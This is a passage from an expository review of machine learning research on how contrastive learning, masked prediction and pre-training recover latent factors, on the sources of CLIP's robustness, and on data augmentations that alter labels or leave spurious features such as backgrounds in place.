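Most of the improvement on rendered scenes came from the natural pairs rather than the new loss. On faces, natural pairs doubled the score when augmentation was weak. With strong augmentation, natural pairs made InfoNCE slightly worse, and AdaSSL was only about 0.005 better than ordinary training on edited copies. Hand-made augmentations can therefore be hard to beat on a particular task, even when they imitate natural variation crudely.

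For video, Zhang and colleagues tested AdaSSL on moving handwritten digits whose velocity changed at random between two segments. AdaSSL retained more information about both the digit and its velocity than the standard methods did. They offer no proof that it recovers the latent factors.

### Captions and private factors

An image and its caption are harder to model as two steps in the same latent space, because each has features that the other cannot express. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give each modality its own mechanism and its own private factors:

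image := f₁(c, s, m₁),  text := f₂(c, s̃, m₂)

The content c is the same in both modalities, and s̃ is an altered version of the style s. The private factors m₁ might include the angle of a spotlight, and m₂ might include the choice of phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues prove that contrastive training with one encoder per modality block-identifies the content. As in the theorem for augmented images, the latent factors must be continuous and the number of content factors must be known.

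They tested this on rendered scenes with generated descriptions. Each description gave the object's shape and approximate position, which counted as content. It also named the object's colour from one of three randomly chosen palettes, so colour was only loosely shared and counted as style. The encoders captured shape and position well once their outputs had three or four dimensions. They mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which appeared only in the images. A classifier could still identify the type of phrasing with 48–80% accuracy, which the researchers attribute to phrasing being discrete.

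Encoders with more outputs than necessary also stored the object's colour. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any factor the two modalities share, even if the factor's relation across them is noisy or confounded.

The theorem also assumes that private factors are independent of content. If captions name only the animal, the landscape is private to the photograph but not independent of the animal. An image encoder can then lower its loss by using pasture to predict that the caption mentions a cow, especially if the animal is small or partly hidden.

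### What a mask leaves to be inferred

Masked prediction creates its two views by splitting a single input into a visible part and a hidden part. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that high-level latent factors cause lower-level ones, which in turn cause the pixels. For any mask, they define c as the smallest set of latent factors that accounts for everything the visible part reveals about the hidden part. They prove that a masked autoencoder recovers c up to an invertible transformation if the dimensions are right and the encoder and decoder meet further conditions.

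A small example shows why the mask matters. Suppose the type of animal determines its head and body, the head determines patches 1 and 2 of an image, and the body determines patches 3 and 4. Each step also adds some random detail.

| Hidden patches | Visible patches | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | head |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4 | type of animal |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 | head and body |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | body |

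If half of the head is visible, the model can complete it from details of that particular head. To make the model rely on the type of animal alone, the mask must hide one whole part and leave the other visible. Hiding too little or too much prevents this. Block size also matters, because only two of the six ways to hide two single patches hide a whole part, while masking a block the size of a head or body always does.

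Kong and colleagues varied how much of each image they hid during training on ImageNet. They fitted linear classifiers and also tested them on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Shape bias measures how much a classifier relies on shape instead of texture.

| Proportion hidden | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 47.5% | 53.6% | 60.1% | 67.4% | 63.0% |
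| ImageNet-R accuracy | 14.6% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| Shape bias | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

All three measures peak at 75%, as expected if intermediate masks recover higher-level factors. But the theory does not predict where the peak should be, and hiding 90% still worked better on ImageNet than hiding 50%. Increasing the block size from 8 to 16 pixels raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.6% to 69.0%. The result for 32-pixel blocks is unclear because the paper's table lists 73.3% but its text describes a large drop.

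Random masks ignore the boundaries between parts of an image. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is why masked autoencoders do worse than contrastive methods when a linear classifier has to recognise objects, since the designers of contrastive methods choose edits that preserve the class. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) adopts the same hierarchical account, in which the encoder estimates the shared information and the decoder uses it to fill in the hidden patches.

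### Causes or only shared information

Most of these theorems concern shared information, even when a causal model motivates them. The results of Zimmermann, Rusak and their colleagues depend on the distribution of pairs and don't establish which latent factor causes which. Daunhawer and colleagues allow content to cause style, but their method does not discover that causal link. Kong and colleagues make the most use of a causal graph, because it determines what the two parts of an image share, but their theorem recovers only the shared factors, not the graph.

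Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that this is a general pattern. Finding latent variables requires some known invariance, which need not come from a causal intervention, but finding the arrows between them generally requires causal assumptions. Yao and colleagues also point out that a change between video frames is often neither a standard intervention, because the noise terms are not redrawn, nor a counterfactual, because other variables keep changing over time.

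They demonstrated the first point with three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃. In the second dataset, they gave z₂ a new distribution but generated z₃ from the old value of z₂. No real intervention works like this, since changing a cause should change its effects. Still, the distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, and a method designed for interventions recovered both (R² of 0.86 and 0.87) but not z₂ (R² of 0.07).

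The factor that two views share may even be the confounder. In the model of cows and camels, the country influences both landscape and animal, just as the type of animal influences head and body in the masking example. If a mask hides the whole animal and leaves the landscape visible, the hidden and visible parts share the country as a common cause. A masked autoencoder that worked exactly as the theorem describes would learn to infer the country from the grass and use it to predict a cow.

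## Pre-training on diverse data

A learner that has only seen cows in pasture can use grass to recognise them. A large collection of web images also shows cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons, which makes grass a less reliable guide. The causal argument for pre-training generalises this example in three premises:

1. A broad dataset contains data from many environments.
2. Minimising the average loss over these environments favours features whose relation to the target is stable.
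3. Fine-tuning on the target task keeps those features.

Schölkopf and colleagues consider this argument as a challenge to causal methods, asking why we shouldn't instead train one huge model on so many interventions that it generalises to the rest. They accept that bigger models and datasets can often do well on robustness benchmarks in the short term, but reply that nobody can test in advance whether the data are diverse enough to prevent the arbitrarily large errors described earlier. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what the training data contained.

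### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cow", so it can work without fine-tuning. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost about 6.

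Comparing such drops can mislead, because a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted test too. Researchers therefore fit a curve β to ordinary ImageNet models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

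In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images by citing earlier experiments, in which training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the effect of language in training, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some models on the images with this text and others on the images with class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same curve. Varying the texts used at test time made no real difference, and contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness.

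Changing the training images made a large difference to effective robustness. Fang and colleagues used SimCLR to train a model on about 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The fine-tuned model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same photographs with their captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

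Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause. Their experiments isolate the choice of images, but image collections differ in other ways besides diversity. For example, a web collection may contain pictures like those in the tests.

### Overlap with the test images

ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet objects, is a new environment for a model trained on photographs, but it may not be for a model trained on images from the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in LAION-400M, a public web dataset for training models like CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

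They started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet. For each test drawing, they deleted every image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training image did, which removed 8.3 million images in total. CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. On the curve for ImageNet models, a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

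But deleting the closest matches leaves other drawings in place. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar dog sketches but keeps many cat sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole environment. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. When the earlier pruning was applied for all the tests together, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

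They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
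| random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

All four datasets are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. When trained without renditions, CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on them. The gap was about as large with 57 million images as with 4 million, so there is no sign that more photographs would close it.

These results support the first premise in its plainest form, since the web contains many environments. They also show that CLIP's benchmark scores are weak evidence of how it performs in environments it has never seen. If the training data include sketches, a test on new sketches mostly measures ordinary generalisation. Natural images still helped, however, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

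### More styles without more images

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied whether diverse training data helps when the test environment really is absent from it. They trained CLIP on datasets of comparable size that combined natural images with different selections of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles, then tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

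| Training data | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| natural images | 19.5% |
| natural images and the four other styles | 30.1% |
| the same, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| the same, plus sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, about 43% of the improvement from the first row to the last, although the training data included no sketches from the benchmark's sketch collection. Diverse data therefore helps even when it does not overlap with the test environment, but it does not replace examples from that environment.

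The third row shows that an additional environment can also teach a new shortcut. For example, if all the sketches in training show cats and cars, a model can learn that a sketch must be one or the other, and it will misclassify a sketched dog. Kempf and colleagues had created a correlation between style and class while trying to add an environment. Using sketches of classes that are not possible answers in the test avoids this problem. Doodles remained too difficult even for the models trained on many styles. The researchers attribute this to a lack of features shared with the other images.

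Outside such experiments, larger datasets are usually also more diverse, and Reizinger and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the size or the diversity helps. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which more pre-training data improved robustness after fine-tuning, while more variety within each class had only a limited effect. But variety within a class is not necessarily the relevant kind. For example, photographs of many breeds of cow, all in pasture, do not help a model distinguish cows from grass.

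A driving experiment shows that broader data can also reduce accuracy in some conditions. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares models trained in one, two or three environments. It varies the diversity of ordinary training data rather than pre-training data, but it tests the same premise that broader data improves robustness. Going from one environment to two raised accuracy from 60.6% to 70.1% in one unseen urban condition. In two conditions where the models already did well, going from one environment to three lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 96.7% and from 99.1% to 94.1%. Someone concerned with the worst case would accept this trade-off, but someone who expects mostly familiar conditions might not.

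### Why diversity can favour a stable rule

The second premise does not follow from the first, because a dataset can contain every environment that matters and still include too little data from some of them, as the calculation for Colored MNIST showed.

Even so, diversity can favour the stable rule in a way this calculation does not capture. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) train a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a copying task. Each sequence contains a trigger token followed by an output token. When the trigger appears again, the model must repeat the output. If the trigger is A, then "… A X … A" should continue with X.

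Each training sequence has ℓ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the output and the second trigger, so the output is always at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at position 2ℓ + 3. The model can therefore solve the task in two ways. It can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, a mechanism called an induction head, or it can memorise positions, for instance that the answer is at position 12 when the second trigger is at position 23. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the induction head works when the two runs of irrelevant tokens differ in length.

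The average loss cannot choose between them, so the choice depends on how training proceeds. Sequences with a given ℓ strengthen only the positional rule for that ℓ, whereas sequences of every length strengthen the same copying rule for a given trigger. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance with the ratio

R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all lengths)

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. With a single gap length, R is 1. With ten equally common lengths it is 0.34 if they run from 1 to 10, but 0.14 if they run from 10 to 19, so the number of environments is not a sufficient measure of diversity. The theorem says that the model generalises to unequal gaps if R is below a threshold and fails on some of them if R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of possible triggers, because the evidence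 for copying is split among the triggers.

Kawata and colleagues prove this for a one-layer model that takes one large training step for each of its two weight matrices and receives each token's predecessor as part of its input. This model is much simpler than a full language model, but the result provides a mechanism for the second premise. A rule that holds everywhere accumulates support from all the data, while each local shortcut gets support only from the part where it holds.

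Experiments with slightly larger models also show that this takes time. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) inserted 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens, into ten templates that acted as different kinds of surrounding text. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in, then tested it in the others. Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates, but with very low diversity, some never learned to recall them in new ones, however long they trained. High diversity slowed learning at first, so an intermediate level worked best when training was short.

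Behnia and colleagues also transplanted the input and output layers of a model trained on diverse data into a new model. The remaining layers could then learn a general solution from data that had previously been too uniform. This is close to what pre-training is supposed to achieve, but on a very small scale.

In practice, pre-trained features can retain information about the environment. Pathology models learn from large collections of tissue slides, which hospitals prepare and scan differently. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the dominant directions of the models' feature space encoded where a slide had been digitised. Fine-tuning designed for invariance made this information less prominent. When the researchers then grouped slide images from five unseen centres by their features, the groups no longer matched the centres (a score of 0.01, where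 0 is chance and 1 a perfect match) and corresponded much better to the difference between normal and cancerous tissue (0.67).

### What fine-tuning does to the features

Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared it with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on top of the fixed pre-trained network, and averaged the results over ten datasets with distribution shifts.

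| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| fine-tuning the whole network | 85% | 59% |

A model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Let the correct rule be y = x₁ + x₂. The pre-trained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it equals y. A new final layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

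Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1, and the model is then correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. It does not change b₂, because x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the fine-tuning data but underestimates the effect of x₂ by 21% when x₂ is not 0.

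Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. They propose training the final layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v is already 1 when the second stage begins, so nothing else needs to change. On the ten datasets, this two-stage method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point before the shift and 10 points after it. Ordinary fine-tuning can beat linear probing alone if the pre-trained features are poor or the shift is small.

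*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* reports that when the fine-tuning dataset is small, models pre-trained on the biggest web datasets, such as LAION-2B, can be less robust than models pre-trained on smaller, curated ones.

### Biases that pre-training cannot correct

The third premise has a further difficulty, which remains even if fine-tuning distorts nothing. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analyse logistic regression that starts from pre-trained weights. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

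final weights = part fixed by the fine-tuning data + part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs

Pre-training affects only the second part. If all the fine-tuning photographs show daylight, pre-training can determine how the model responds to darkness. But if the photographs include both pasture and sand in enough combinations with both animals, the fine-tuning data alone determine how much weight the model gives the landscape. If 90% of the cows stand in pasture and 90% of the camels on sand, the model will use the landscape as a cue no matter how many cows on beaches the pre-training data included.

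The result implies that if every cow stood in pasture and every camel on sand, the data could not separate animal from landscape, and pre-training could determine which one the model uses. Oddly, a few cows on sand would remove that influence, even though the landscape would still help predict the animal. This holds exactly only for a linear model trained to convergence. In practice, a pre-trained network may learn more from the few exceptions, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention work on language that found this.

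They tested the idea by altering ImageNet. In one version, they gave the training images a colour tint that was correlated with the class, then broke the correlation at test time. Fine-tuned pre-trained models were hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. When the tint appeared only at test time, or the test images were upside down, the pre-trained models did substantially better.

The same pattern appeared with natural shifts. Among 55 models with different kinds of pre-training, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, many had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. The original CLIP, without fine-tuning, lost only half as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as ordinary models did.

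If pre-training handles unfamiliar inputs and the fine-tuning data determine the biases, a small but carefully balanced dataset should be enough for fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on recognising blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They paired photographs of women with edited copies in which only the hair colour had changed, like the paired film reviews described earlier. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images produced a more robust model than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. The 64 images included no men, so the model had to rely on pre-training to apply what it learned to men.

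### Pre-trained knowledge as a confounder

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, give pre-training a less favourable place in the causal graph. In few-shot learning, a model has to learn a new class from a handful of labelled examples, often one or five, and it usually starts from a pre-trained network. Their graph contains the pre-trained knowledge D, the features X of an image, a representation C of those features in terms of what the network already knows, and the label Y:

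D → X,  D → C,  X → C,  X → Y,  C → Y

D influences the features X and also affects the label Y through C, so it confounds the relation between them. For example, if a network has learned a strong feature for grass and all five labelled photographs of lions show them standing on grass, the classifier may learn to associate grass with the label "lion". Yue and colleagues found that stronger pre-trained networks improved accuracy on average but could reduce it for test images that looked unlike the labelled examples.

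Their correction averages over the pre-trained knowledge instead of accepting it as it comes:

P(Y | do(X)) = sum over d of P(Y | X, d, C = g(X, d)) × P(d)

where g computes the representation C. Nobody can pre-train a network on every possible dataset, so in practice they divide up the knowledge of a single network. They split its features into groups, or use the classes from pre-training, and average the resulting predictions. This improved accuracy on standard few-shot benchmarks.

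The causal interpretation is open to doubt. A confounder must vary to create a correlation, but within one experiment every image passes through the same pre-trained network, and the groups of features are parts of that network rather than alternative values of D. Better accuracy also does not show that the method removed confounding, because averaging several classifiers tends to reduce errors when labels are scarce, whatever the causal graph.

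The lion example remains a problem for the third premise, and one can explain it without calling D a confounder. The coincidence is in the five photographs, and pre-training makes it easy to exploit by supplying a ready-made feature for grass. This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning data determine which of the available features a model uses.

### What next-token prediction recovers

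Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token in a large and varied body of text. A common final step computes the probability of token y after context x as

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′)

where f(x) represents the context and g(y) the token. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ removes the denominator:

log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

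If two models assign the same probabilities to every token, the right-hand sides must be equal. With enough sufficiently different tokens, the two models' context representations must then be linear transformations of each other. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2020 proof of this kind by Roeder and colleagues and connect it to later evidence that language models represent many concepts linearly.

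*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), by Liu, Gong and colleagues, goes beyond agreement between models and relates their representations to discrete latent concepts, which it assumes generate the text. Under further conditions, the representation learned through next-token prediction is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. If a passage makes it 95% likely that the animal is a cow and 5% likely that it is a camel, a linear function of the representation can recover the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, which is about 2.9. The researchers found supporting evidence in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families.

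These probabilities reflect all the evidence in the context, whether or not it is causally relevant. If the passage mentions an Alpine meadow, "cow" becomes more likely because cows and meadows often appear together, which is also why grass helps an image classifier recognize cows. An ideal next-token predictor should use this association, because it improves predictions on the training text.

Recovering two concepts also does not reveal which one causes the other. Let A and B be two yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, that agree in 90% of texts. A model in which A causes B can generate exactly the same text as one in which B causes A, so both have the same ideal next-token predictor. But if someone intervenes to make A true, B is true with probability 0.9 if A causes B and 0.5 if B causes A. Broader text can help if it comes from environments where one of the mechanisms has changed,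 or if it describes what happened when people intervened. The theorem about concepts relies on neither kind of text, so it provides no evidence that a model has learned the causal direction.

Models can also be trained directly on causal questions. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) trained small models on artificial counterfactual questions. The models succeeded on a new distribution only when the hidden values in their training data were at least as diverse as about ten equally common values. Unlike ordinary text, however, these exercises specify the counterfactual task in advance.

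## Where the assumed invariances fail

Augmentation, self-supervised learning and pre-training all assume that some factor can vary without changing the right answer. But an edit may change the label, leave a spurious factor unchanged, remove something that a later task needs, or change several factors together. Not all of these failures are evidence against the causal account, and some are easier than others to detect in advance without labels or records of the environment.

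### Edits that change the label

A mirrored photograph of a cow still shows a cow, but a mirrored "turn left" sign becomes a "turn right" sign, and a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Colour distortion can hide the yellow tint of jaundiced skin, although varying the stain colour helped in the tumour-detection experiment described earlier.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, prove a simple consequence. Let f*(x) be the correct label of an image x, and let T(x) be an edited copy that keeps the original label y. If the edit changes the correct label but the model f fits the augmented training data perfectly, then

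f(T(x)) = y ≠ f*(T(x))

The model is therefore wrong about the edited image. Collecting more photographs and editing them the same way would only produce more wrong labels.

Whether an edit preserves the label can depend on its strength as well as its type. Rotating a 6 by 15° leaves it a 6, but rotating it by 180° turns it into a 9. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test loss using the largest change an augmentation can make to an input. Larger changes reduce memorisation of individual examples but move the training distribution further from the real one.

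The best augmentation strength can also differ between classes. Balestriero and colleagues tested six pre-trained networks on crops of ImageNet pictures. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes, 8% was enough for the networks to recognize the label, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%.

### Classes that lose accuracy

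Balestriero and colleagues trained networks with random crops and lowered the minimum crop size from 100% of the image to 8%. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% for barn spiders and from 62% to 40% for academic gowns. They also fitted a linear classifier for 10,000 species on top of the frozen networks. On this new task, stronger cropping during pre-training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

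Much of the accuracy loss in individual ImageNet classes came from the labels used for testing. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although many pictures show several objects or fit more than one class. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, scored the predictions against annotations that list every plausible label. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. With these labels, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy for barn spiders.

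They attribute the remaining damage to overlap between classes. Suppose 10% of wheel photographs show a wheel attached to a car, and cropping makes 20% of car photographs look like these. If the dataset contains as many cars as wheels, two-thirds of the similar pictures are labeled "car". A classifier is most accurate if it calls them all cars, which gets 10% of the wheels wrong. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not help, but cropping the cars more gently does. If only 5% of the car photographs looked like attached wheels, "wheel" would be the better answer.

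Kirichenko and colleagues tested both remedies on ImageNet. The last column shows average accuracy for the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most.

| Random crops | All classes | Harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| strong, but none for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| strong, but milder for the 50 classes that attract the most new errors | 76.7% | 56.3% |

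Exempting the harmed classes from augmentation reduced their accuracy further, but changing the augmentation for the classes that other images were mistaken for recovered part of the lost accuracy, with almost no drop in overall accuracy.

About half of the confusions in the most affected classes involved similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another fifth involved objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. These cases are the most relevant to causal explanations, because a crop can remove the gown, which determined the label, and keep only the mortarboard. If the label remains "academic gown", the model is then trained on the spurious feature.

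*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports effects similar to those of cropping for augmentations that combine several images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tests on five datasets a method for narrowing the accuracy gap between classes.

The causal account predicts the damage from mirrored road signs, because mirroring intervenes on a cause of the label. But it does not explain every loss of accuracy within a class. Balestriero and colleagues also found that weight decay, which penalises large weights without changing the images, reduces accuracy for some classes. So a loss of accuracy in one class does not by itself show that an assumed invariance has failed.

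Anyone who knows the task can rule out mirroring road signs before training. Unlabelled photographs alone cannot show that mirroring is a problem, since the same photographs could be used to detect arrows, where mirroring is harmless. The overlap between cars and wheels is harder to foresee. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' errors class by class, which requires labelled test images.

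### Spurious factors that stay the same

An edit can preserve every label but leave a spurious factor unchanged. For example, crops and colour changes usually leave a cow on grass, so a contrastive encoder encodes the landscape as content. Spurious factors can also remain when text edits cover too few features or pre-training data has too little variety.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, build a causal model of a single training batch. They call one member of each positive pair the anchor and treat it as a label. A batch of N pairs then becomes a classification task with N classes, in which the model has to assign each remaining view to its anchor. For masked prediction, the anchor is the complete image and the other view is the masked version. Each remaining view x⁺ follows the equation

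x⁺ := F(s, anchor) + noise

where s is an unobserved factor, such as background or texture, that is irrelevant to the later task. The relation between s and the anchor may change from batch to batch, but the function F stays the same.

Qiang and colleagues argue that self-supervised models use s to match the pairs. Suppose a batch contains a cow on grass and a camel on sand, and the model has to match a blurred crop to one of them. If the shape in the crop favours the camel by 3 to 1 and the background favours the cow by 9 to 1, the cow is the better guess. Against the same background odds, the camel would be the better guess if the shape were clear enough to favour it by 1,000 to 1.

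Under the proof's assumptions, the best model ignores s only if s carries no information about the anchor. The proof therefore does not support its conclusion that the best model gives s no weight when pairs are easy to tell apart. For example, when shapes are clear, the background still counts as evidence but rarely decides the answer.

### Batches matched by background

Their remedy is to choose batches in which s is independent of the anchor:

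p(x⁺, anchor, s) = p(x⁺ | anchor, s) × p(anchor) × p(s)

This is the distribution that would result from an intervention that set s independently of the anchor. Qiang and colleagues prove that a model trained on such batches has the lowest worst-case risk. The proof assumes that x⁺ determines both s and the anchor, apart from noise, and that the environments are diverse enough that any model relying on s does worse than guessing in at least one.

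Since nobody observes s, the method has to estimate it:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate s for each pair.
2. Use the estimate to calculate how probable each anchor is given s. This list of probabilities is the pair's balancing score.
3. Pick one pair at random and fill the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to its own.

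If s represents the landscape, a cow on grass will share a batch with sheep and horses on grass. The grass then no longer identifies the right anchor, so the encoder has to use the animal's shape.

Qiang and colleagues applied the method to SimCLR and a masked autoencoder. They tested it on Waterbirds, whose training images mostly show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and on a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST with the colour scheme reversed at test time.

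| Test | SimCLR | SimCLR, matched batches | Masked autoencoder | Masked autoencoder, matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 22.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 12.7% | 23.5% | 15.1% | 24.9% |

Every score improved, but the remaining errors are large. Random guessing between two kinds of bird would be right half the time, so 24.9% accuracy in the worst group means the classifier still relies heavily on the background.

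The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Matched batches raised SimCLR's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 70.5% to 73.7%, although that test does not change the background. Matching makes the images in a batch more alike and the proxy task harder, which may help whether or not s is spurious. In a control experiment, starting SimCLR from the autoencoder's weights reduced accuracy, so the autoencoder's features do not explain the gain. The experiment does not separate the effect of removing spurious cues from that of harder batches. Some reported figures are also inconsistent, including PACS averages that do not match the scores they summarise.

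The method needs no labels, but it cannot check that s is the factor to ignore. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying s depends on a strong assumption about its distribution. If the autoencoder captured the animal's shape instead of the landscape, the method would put similar animals on different backgrounds into the same batch, and training would then favour the landscape.

Balancing the dataset is not a reliable solution either. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) found that resampling the training data with known group information did not consistently improve the features that self-supervised models learned, possibly because two crops of the same photograph still share a background, no matter how many cows on sand the dataset contains. The paper instead creates additional views inside the network by pruning its final layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on four datasets.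 According to Qiang and colleagues, *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) gives less weight to examples that may contain spurious correlations.

The causal account predicts these failures. A practitioner can anticipate part of the problem by listing what the augmentations leave unchanged. Replacing the background and comparing the outputs, as described earlier, would then show whether the encoder uses the background. Neither check requires labels, but deciding that the background is spurious requires knowledge of the task or of other environments.

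### Tasks that need the discarded style

The opposite problem arises when training removes a useful factor. Colour can distinguish flower species, for example, but colour distortion trains an encoder to ignore it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of loss for rotation in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020). They trained contrastive models on 100 ImageNet classes, then fitted one linear classifier to recognise the objects and another to predict which of four angles an image had been rotated by.

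| Training | Rotation angle | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| standard augmentations | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| standard augmentations and rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| the same, with separate embedding spaces | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation to the augmentations removed much of the information about the angle and slightly reduced object accuracy as well.

The separate embedding spaces in the last row are outputs that share most of the network but train on different pairs. In the rotation space, the model has to represent two copies of an image alike if they have the same rotation but different colours, while copies with different rotations count as negative examples. This space therefore has to preserve rotation and ignore colour. A colour space does the reverse, and another space ignores both. The shared part of the network has to retain enough information for all of them.

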